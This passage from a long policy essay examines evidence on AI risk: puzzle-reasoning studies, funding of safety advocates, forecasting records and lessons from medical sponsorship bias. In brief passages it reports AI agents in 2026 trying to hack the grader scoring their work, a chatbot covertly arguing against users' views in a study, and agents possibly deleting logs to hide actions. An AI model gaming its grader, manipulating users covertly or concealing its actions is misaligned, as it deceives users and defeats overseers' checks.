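Occasional mistakes on single moves explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves almost never. Its success rate would drop sharply on longer puzzles even though its skill at each move stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

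A Spanish group with no model to sell then repeated Apple's two most disputed puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't explain a failure. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing they used only solvable cases, and the model handled as many as 100 pairs. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple was therefore largely right about Tower of Hanoi but largely wrong about River Crossing.

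The remaining disagreement is about whether models should be tested with tools. Lawrence Chan of METR asked why anyone should judge a language model without a code interpreter when ordinary chatbots come with one. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to a student wanting to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. Their test makes sense for studying how models reason, but Chan's question is more useful to an official who wants to know what AI systems can do in practice.

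Later work supports a narrow version of Apple's result. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models on logic problems in which each step depends on the previous ones. Even frontier models collapsed as the problems got deeper, but not when they could write and run code. *LEAD* (2026), which reused two of Apple's puzzles, cites recent findings that such failures often come from mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to plan.

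Errors of that kind can be fixed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how fairly small models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The researchers asked for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of a perfect million-move run, and requiring four gives about 99%. The researchers had to divide the task into steps themselves, which is much harder for most real work than for a puzzle.

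The broader conclusion fared worse. In June 2025 Marcus approvingly quoted an engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis seventeen months later, with a proof that first ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. What a model can't do without tools turned out to be a poor guide to what people can do with models that have them. Long tasks are still hard, though. The best model tested on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from October, was GPT-6 Astra, which completed 37 of 77 tasks.

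### Who pays the advocates

A few people who made fortunes in technology supply much of the money for AI safety advocacy. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and many smaller groups. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another large donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth roughly $665 million on paper.

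Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. So some funders of warnings about AI have also owned part of an AI company, which could bias them in either direction. Olson adds that many safety research organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models.

Advocates also have careers and audiences to protect. A researcher at a nonprofit that exists to prevent a catastrophe would have to find another job if that catastrophe became implausible. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator who fears AI could be catastrophic, thanked his readers in November because he had "become trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. Anyone hoping for some of that money has a reason not to annoy him. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets"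 of presenting themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe. His main targets build AI, but advocates can also gain status from that role.

Sacks calls this a "Doomer Industrial Complex", alleging that a handful of donors pay for the research, the campaigns and the policy staff, and that everyone involved then cites everyone else. Parts of the accusation are accurate. Politico reported in 2023 that a fellowship program funded mainly by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of staff who worked on AI in congressional offices. Such funding gives a view more prominence, and advocates who share a funder aren't independent sources. But the accusation doesn't explain why so many AI researchers outside these groups gave substantial odds to disaster in the 2024 survey.

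The advocates' best answer is that some of them, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, risked their shares in AI companies to speak, which a nonprofit salary would not explain. OpenAI dropped its threat to Kokotajlo's shares after the public learned of it, but he couldn't have counted on that.

How much this sacrifice proves depends on what the person already believed. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. Someone with that belief has less use for shares that pay off mainly in the other 20% of cases, so giving them up shows that he is sincere, not that he is right. Like Marcus's, his public reputation now depends on one answer turning out to be correct. What a person saw inside the company is more useful evidence than the resignation itself, if others can check it.

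### Two warnings and what became of them

In 2023 Gopal and colleagues, a group of biosecurity researchers around Kevin Esvelt of MIT, ran a hackathon on AI and pandemics. Participants asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and some of them got nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would let more people acquire pandemic agents, however carefully developers had safeguarded the models.

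The warning went well beyond the evidence. The hackathon with Llama 2 had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the model had added. Knowing how to obtain a virus is also different from being able to make one. The later trial by Hong and colleagues had a proper comparison group and found no measurable difference. A hackathon with Llama 2 couldn't have shown that the warning was right, though it may yet prove right for future models.

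An older warning, about "reward hacking", held up well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, described how a system trained to earn a high score might get it without doing the task, perhaps by tampering with whatever measures it. Christiano later left OpenAI to found a safety nonprofit. In 2016 the idea rested mostly on reasoning and toy examples, and was easy to dismiss as science fiction. In 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

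The incident confirmed the paper's prediction that this kind of behavior would occur. Many advocates infer from this prediction that such behavior in a stronger system would end in extinction, which the incident didn't confirm.

### Can AI talk people into things?

Many advocates also warn that AI will become so persuasive that whoever controls it can steer public opinion. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting findings about this.

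In June, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI beat debate champions at changing minds, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The institute is a government body that studies AI risks, so alarming results could help its budget, but donations are hard to exaggerate.

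In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which reported an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

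The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. AI is very good at persuading someone in a conversation about the subject. It is much less persuasive when it slips arguments into everyday use, perhaps because the subject seldom comes up or the argument has to stay mild to remain hidden. Advocates who said AI would out-argue people were right. There is now evidence against those who expect a chatbot to transform a country's politics without anyone noticing, at least for one policy over eight weeks, though a one-point shift might still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The June study is more relevant to a legislator worried about fraud or fundraising, and the November study is a better starting point for one worried about secret political bias.

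### Who has forecast AI better

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting many kinds of events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

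| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities for the four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent. All four happened because language models improved faster than most people expected, so they provide little more evidence than one result would, with a ratio of perhaps 2.5 to 1.

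On the climate questions, experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of clean hydrogen. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

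In this tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The results therefore don't support the claim that people who foresaw AI progress have earned our trust about extinction, or the same claim about careful superforecasters.

More recent forecasts disagree widely. For the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel forecast in April and May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress.

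The AI Futures Project, the advocacy-minded group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

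Both groups' new estimates imply that their earlier forecasts set the date too late, Sentinel's by about three years. The revisions don't show that the new dates are more accurate, and if 2028 ends without such an AI, revising will have been the mistake. The panel forecast a broader milestone, and did so before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer, so part of the 20-year gap reflects differences in the question and the forecast date rather than in temperament.

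None of these exercises scored skeptical academics or safety advocates as groups. The superforecasters weren't academics known for criticizing AI hype, and most of the experts weren't campaigners. People mostly judge the public figures from memory, and they remember selectively in favor of their own side. Advocates tend to cite Marcus's 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", while skeptics cite Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Both examples are real, but neither shows how often Marcus or Hinton was right. To measure that, someone would have to list all of each man's checkable predictions before looking up the results. Forecasts with dates and probabilities are easy to score this way, but "hitting a wall" is too vague to score easily.

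### Putting opponents in the same room

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a study together and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The participants were eleven "concerned" people and eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They exchanged arguments, held video calls and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030.

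The median concerned participant initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Much of that small change had other causes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

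Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both sides also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed most about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

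One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The small effect is not very surprising, because if both sides expected one question to settle most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

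An example from the institute's notes shows how a crux works. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chances, must still be 25%, because anyone who expected to end up lower should lower her estimate now. The question is more useful the further apart the two possible estimates are. A witness who can't name any event that would separate them is telling a committee that no evidence will change her estimate.

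Open Philanthropy, itself an interested party, paid for the collaboration, and its staff helped pick the concerned group. The acknowledgments thank Lawsen and Page Hedley, whom Amodei once hired at OpenAI. The study had only 22 hand-picked participants, so it can't show how common either view is. Still, a funder that wanted to prove the skeptics wrong would have hoped for a different result. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, mentions the "limits" of the method in its subtitle.

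The skeptics were seldom moved by theoretical arguments, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or harmful power-seeking would persuade them. The hacking incidents of 2026 may qualify, and asking the same eleven people again would be an easy way to test whether they meant it. A committee could also ask what difference the gap in risk estimates makes to policy. One skeptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high".

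## How medicine treats evidence supplied by the seller

Everyone who testifies about AI has an interest in the outcome, so legislators can't wait for a neutral witness. Doctors and drug regulators have been in the same position for decades. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, puts the average cost of a late-stage clinical trial at $35 million and industry's share of trials at about 70%. A company that wants to sell a drug has to show that it works, so most evidence about a new drug comes from the firm that will profit from it.

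Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in medicine. Drug trials resemble one another and most reports name the funder, so company-funded trials are easy to compare with others. Researchers have made hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). Regulators also hold records of trials that companies never published, so researchers can check the published trials against a more complete set.

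### How large the sponsorship effect is

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, which by Sismondo's count covered more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other studies reported favorable results on effectiveness, about 76% of company-sponsored studies would.

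The evidence on harm is much thinner. Only four papers compared it, and their combined ratio of 1.37 has an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to support a conclusion. A narrower but more worrying example comes from *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013), which describes laboratory research on whether a class of anemia drugs could help tumors grow. Of the 34 studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs set off cell signals that might promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed reported this.

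The Cochrane reviewers didn't find sloppy methods that would explain the sponsorship gap. Company studies did as well as others on randomizing patients, concealing the assignments, following patients up and reporting the planned outcomes, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A company's trial could therefore pass all the standard quality checks and still give too favorable a picture of the drug.

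However, a ratio of 1.27 doesn't prove bias, because companies might test better drugs. Suppose a fair trial has a favorable result for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that half of the drugs in independent trials work. Half of the independent trials will then be favorable, and a ratio of 1.27 implies that 63.5% of company trials will be. Companies could reach that figure with fair trials if 72.5% of their drugs worked, and the likelihood ratio would still be 4. They could also reach it if only half of their drugs worked, by getting favorable results for 85% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 2.

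Oostrom separated these possibilities by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials that Wyeth didn't fund. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Its chance of being the most effective treatment in the trial rose from 39% to 67%. Companies did test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but neither fact can explain a gap between trials of the same two drugs. Antidepressants account for most of this result, and the sample of antipsychotic trials was too small to show an effect by itself.

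Companies are still routinely involved in the trials that doctors rely on most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Companies helped fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions that favored the sponsor's product. Company statisticians helped analyze 280 of the 600 trials, and analyzed 125 of those alone. The 89% doesn't measure bias, since researchers probably cite trials of treatments that work more often than trials of treatments that fail. But trials funded only by companies favored the sponsor more often (92%) than trials with mixed funding (80%).

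Some reviews find no sponsorship effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) covers 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or the fibers that feed them. Funding made no significant difference to most results or to the overall conclusions, although it did to conclusions about weight gain. The test was weak, because only 11 of the trials clearly had independent funding. If the true rates of favorable conclusions were 76% for the 40 industry trials and 60% for those 11, a comparison this small would find a significant difference less than one time in five. The evidence in surgery is also mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 studies, of which five found a sponsorship effect and six didn't.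 An official shouldn't assume that every field has the same bias as antidepressant research.

### How a sound trial can still mislead

A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, such as a rival drug given at too low a dose, and then truthfully report that its own drug worked better. Sismondo lists doses, competitors, patients and trial length among the choices companies can turn to their advantage, and he thinks Merck used most of these techniques in testing its painkiller Vioxx.

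The choice of patients can also make a rival treatment look bad. In 1996 an independent review of trials found that the herb St. John's wort helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that even the herb's staunchest supporters didn't claim it worked for patients as seriously depressed as those in the trial. Both findings could be right, and a doctor who read only the headline of the second might wrongly stop recommending the herb to someone with mild symptoms.

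A company can also make a drug look more effective through its choice of outcome or analysis. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials in which the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed to beat a placebo. The published article combined the trials and used a method other than the primary one to handle patients who had dropped out, which produced a statistically significant result. The abstract reported that result, but the separate failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the primary method, the difference between the drug and the placebo was not significant.

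The simplest way to mislead is to leave a trial unpublished. Turner and colleagues traced seven trials that the developers of the antidepressant vilazodone ran before it went on sale. Only the two successful trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who read every published trial would have seen none of the five failures.

Oostrom's results suggest that missing trials matter most. When she added the unpublished trials she could find, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%. She estimated that the fall would be 50% to 90% if she also allowed for many others that nobody could find, depending on how many she assumed. The features of trial design she could measure explained about 4% of the effect, but this figure is very uncertain. It also leaves out the choice of competitor, because she compared only trials of the same drugs.

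Finally, a company can publish an honest result and draw too strong a conclusion from it. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in company studies as in others. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* gives an example from animal research on heart drugs. The independent studies measured larger benefits, but 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones.

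### Registration and the regulator's files

Trial registration helps others notice when a trial's results never appear. Researchers enter the trial in a public database before they enroll patients, usually with the outcome they plan to measure. The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but registration was slow until the leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The following year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to report results.

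Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, to see whether reporting had improved. The FDA sees the plans for a trial before the trial starts, and a company seeking approval must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. FDA reviewers can therefore judge each trial by the outcome the company chose in advance. Doctors who rely on journals don't get this protection unless they look up the FDA's reviews.

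| | Older antidepressants (approved 1987–2002) | Newer antidepressants (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit over placebo, according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average benefit over placebo, according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The benefits are given in standard deviations so that results from different trials can be compared. In the journals, the older drugs looked about a third more effective than they were, and the newer ones about a fifth. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, they found almost no exaggeration for the newer drugs.

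Registration probably explains part of the improvement. Oostrom also found that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. But lawsuits and bad publicity were pushing companies in the same direction, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are harder to hide.

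Enforcement has been poor. Oostrom looked for 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in her data. By 2022 the American government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines from people who reported late or not at all, but it did not fine them. Even without enforcement, registration lets outsiders count the missing trials.

### Raw data and graded certainty

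With the raw data, outsiders can check whether a company excluded inconvenient patients or tried several analyses and published only the most favorable. The FDA's statisticians can do this with the data that companies submit, but other researchers rarely can. In Siena and colleagues' sample of 600 trials, 371 promised to share data, and only 16 had made it available. Of the 303 trials funded only by companies, just one had done so. These company-funded trials were, however, more likely than the others to publish their full plans.

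Reviewers who can't get the missing evidence can at least report how much doubt it leaves. GRADE, a system that Cochrane and many medical panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flawed methods, conflicting results, evidence that doesn't quite fit the question, imprecise estimates, or signs that some studies are missing.

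Consider a reviewer judging, from journals alone, whether vilazodone relieves depression better than a placebo. The reviewer starts at high certainty because both published trials were randomized. Suppose the trials are also well run, agree with each other and involve the right patients. The reviewer then learns that five other completed trials were never published, and lowers the rating one level to moderate for publication bias.

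The new rating is a warning, but it doesn't correct the estimate. Vilazodone's benefit over a placebo was 0.28 standard deviations in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. No rating system could have produced the second number without the missing trials. GRADE also depends on judgment, since two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a problem should lower the rating by one level or two, but it has the advantage of requiring them to say where they disagree. Cochrane applied the same labels to its own review, rating the evidence moderate for favorable results, low for favorable conclusions and very low for harm.

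### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

The easiest remedy is to make people disclose their interests and let the audience decide how much to discount their claims. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers, who could study the jar up close, sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

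Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $3 more than those who didn't. But the advice they received was about $4 higher, so their guesses were still higher.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers expected the estimators to discount their advice, so they raised it to compensate, as the biased advocate does in the model of cheap talk. They also felt less guilty about exaggerating to someone who had been warned. The researchers' later paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms further.

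Coin-jar experiments leave out much of what restrains real advisers. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some researchers think that feedback, penalties and professional norms prevent the harm. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is reasonable, because most biased experts believe their own advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, repeats the coin-jar task with advisers who have reputations to protect, and suggests that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

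Doctors reacted more strongly to funding disclosures than the coin jars might suggest. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the American government's medical research agency), or didn't mention funding.

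Naming a company as the funder cut the odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug by about a third compared with not mentioning funding, and by about half compared with naming the government agency. Doctors also judged company-funded trials less rigorous and had less confidence in their results, whether the trials were rigorous or poor. Even so, they gave rigor more weight than funding. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one.

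This experiment cannot show whether the doctors discounted too much, because an invented drug has no true effect to compare with their judgment. They also knew the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. The coin-jar experiment did have a true value, and people who knew about the conflict of interest still discounted too little.

### Whether funding itself should count against a trial

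Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled by their result and argued that a trial's rigor should be the main test of its credibility, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports. A company that runs a large, careful trial should get credit for it, and will have less reason to pay for one if doctors distrust the result anyway. An average is also a poor guide to a single trial, since some sponsors hide nothing. In Turner and colleagues' newer group of four drugs, the eight unsuccessful trials that journals omitted or misreported involved only two of the drugs.

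Lisa Bero, senior author of the 2012 version of the Cochrane review, took the opposite view and wanted reviewers to treat industry sponsorship as a factor that raises the risk of bias, like poor randomization (Medical Xpress, 2012). Sismondo, another author of that version, agrees. He points out that funding has a measurable effect in a predictable direction, which the usual quality checks fail to detect. Both have a professional stake in the importance of their finding, but it does answer Kesselheim and colleagues' main point. If rigorous methods removed the sponsorship effect, Cochrane's quality checks would have explained the gap, and they did not.

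Asking why funding predicts the result helps settle the dispute. Money can't change what happens to a patient in a blinded trial, but the company providing it usually controls the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, and readers often can't see how it used that control. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 trials and reports that 81% favored the drug when the funder held the data and publication rights, compared with 63% when it didn't. That difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, but it fits with Oostrom's finding that unpublished trials cause most of the sponsorship effect.

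A sensible rule would therefore count company funding against a trial when readers can't see the rest of the record, and count it less as the company discloses more. A company that has registered its trials, published all the results and shared the data has removed most of the reasons for distrust. Choosing a weak competitor should still count against a trial, because full disclosure doesn't make the comparison fair. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, already recommends that researchers describe exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, which is more useful than only stating who paid.

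### Which remedies carry over to AI

AI has no public registry of the tests developers run on their models. Creating one would be technically easy. A company could file an entry on the day it starts a test, naming the model, the tasks, the software around the model and the score that would count as a warning. Making companies use the registry would be harder. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them, but AI companies announce results on their own websites. Governments could fill the journals' role by ignoring unregistered tests when they buy a model or read a risk report.

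The number of tests is another difficulty. A drug trial takes years and costs millions, while a developer can run thousands of automated tests on a model in a week, so a complete registry would be too long to read. If companies had to register only the tests they planned to cite, they could try each one privately first. A better compromise would be a short list of required tests for every major model, with a registry entry for each test whether or not the model does well.

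Medicine's slow accumulation of evidence doesn't work for AI. Prozac is the same molecule today as when the FDA approved it in 1987, so Turner and colleagues could correct the record decades later and still help patients. In Oostrom's sample, the median time from registering a trial to publishing it was four years. A correction that took four years to reach the public would describe an AI model that few people still used. Re-analysis has to happen within weeks to affect a decision about release, so reviewers need the records while the company is still testing.

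The records of an AI test are in some ways easier to share than a drug company's. They are mostly transcripts of what the model did, with no patients to protect, although they may contain trade secrets or instructions for making weapons. A regulator could read them in confidence, as the FDA does with company files. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey shows the value of such access, because the published summary had left out the more worrying first answers. However, the FDA can demand a drug's complete file because it can refuse to let the company sell the drug, while AI evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

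Oostrom's method would transfer well to models the public can use. Researchers could collect the scores that developers announced for their own models, along with those that rivals and outsiders reported for the same models on the same tests. The average difference would estimate the sponsorship effect in AI. Researchers would have to match the version of the model and the software around it, since mismatches in these made o3's two FrontierMath scores hard to compare. Oostrom found the largest sponsorship effect, 83%, when she compared trials funded by different companies, so rivals' scores warrant as much suspicion as the developer's own.

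A deeper problem is that AI research lacks agreed outcomes. Turner and colleagues could combine 29 trials of the newer antidepressants because psychiatrists measure depression on a few standard scales. AI researchers have no such scale for deception or loss of control, and they often replace a benchmark once models do well on it. Without a common measure, a reviewer can't tell whether two developers' reassuring results agree, and a developer has more freedom to pick the outcome that suits it.

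The trial with 153 novices shows how GRADE works without a common measure. Suppose we ask whether the best models of December 2026 help beginners with laboratory work on viruses. The trial was randomized, so the evidence starts at high certainty. It drops one level because the confidence interval is wide, and another because the participants used models from mid-2025. The result is low certainty, and a strict reviewer might lower it further for imprecision.

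The system is less helpful for claims about catastrophe. Researchers can't test claims about human extinction in a randomized trial, so almost all the evidence on either side would get the lowest rating. Officials who waited for moderate certainty would never act on such a danger, but they would have to act on nearly everything if very low certainty were enough.

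## The cost of acting needlessly and the cost of acting too late

An official whose evidence supports only very low certainty still has to decide, and she will sometimes be wrong whichever way she leans. She therefore needs to know how bad a false alarm and a missed danger would each be. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the harm from such mistakes should also affect what scientists conclude. This matters here because many of the scientists work for employers who would be hurt by only one of the two mistakes.

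### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that error would do. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument about it:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
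4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

The cost of a mistake affects how much evidence scientists need before accepting a claim. For example, we want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. But the cost isn't itself evidence, so scientists can't use it to justify believing whatever they would like to be true.

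Rudner wrote about the final verdict, but Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found similar choices earlier in the work, where outsiders rarely see them. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumors. Pathologists have read the same slides at least three times: for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The tumor counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

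The rules will be too weak if a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless, which will miss some cancers, and too strict if the pathologist treats them all as malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally limit the effect of either bias, but the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other signs of poisoning, so an expert could tell which rats had received high doses.

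The rats on the lowest dose of dioxin had no significant increase in tumors, which some scientists took as a sign that small doses are safe. But each group had only 50 rats. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no extra cases. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

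AI evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. When an agent deletes a log file, someone has to decide whether it was hiding what it had done or tidying up. If a report gives only the final count, readers can't tell how many such decisions went into it.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

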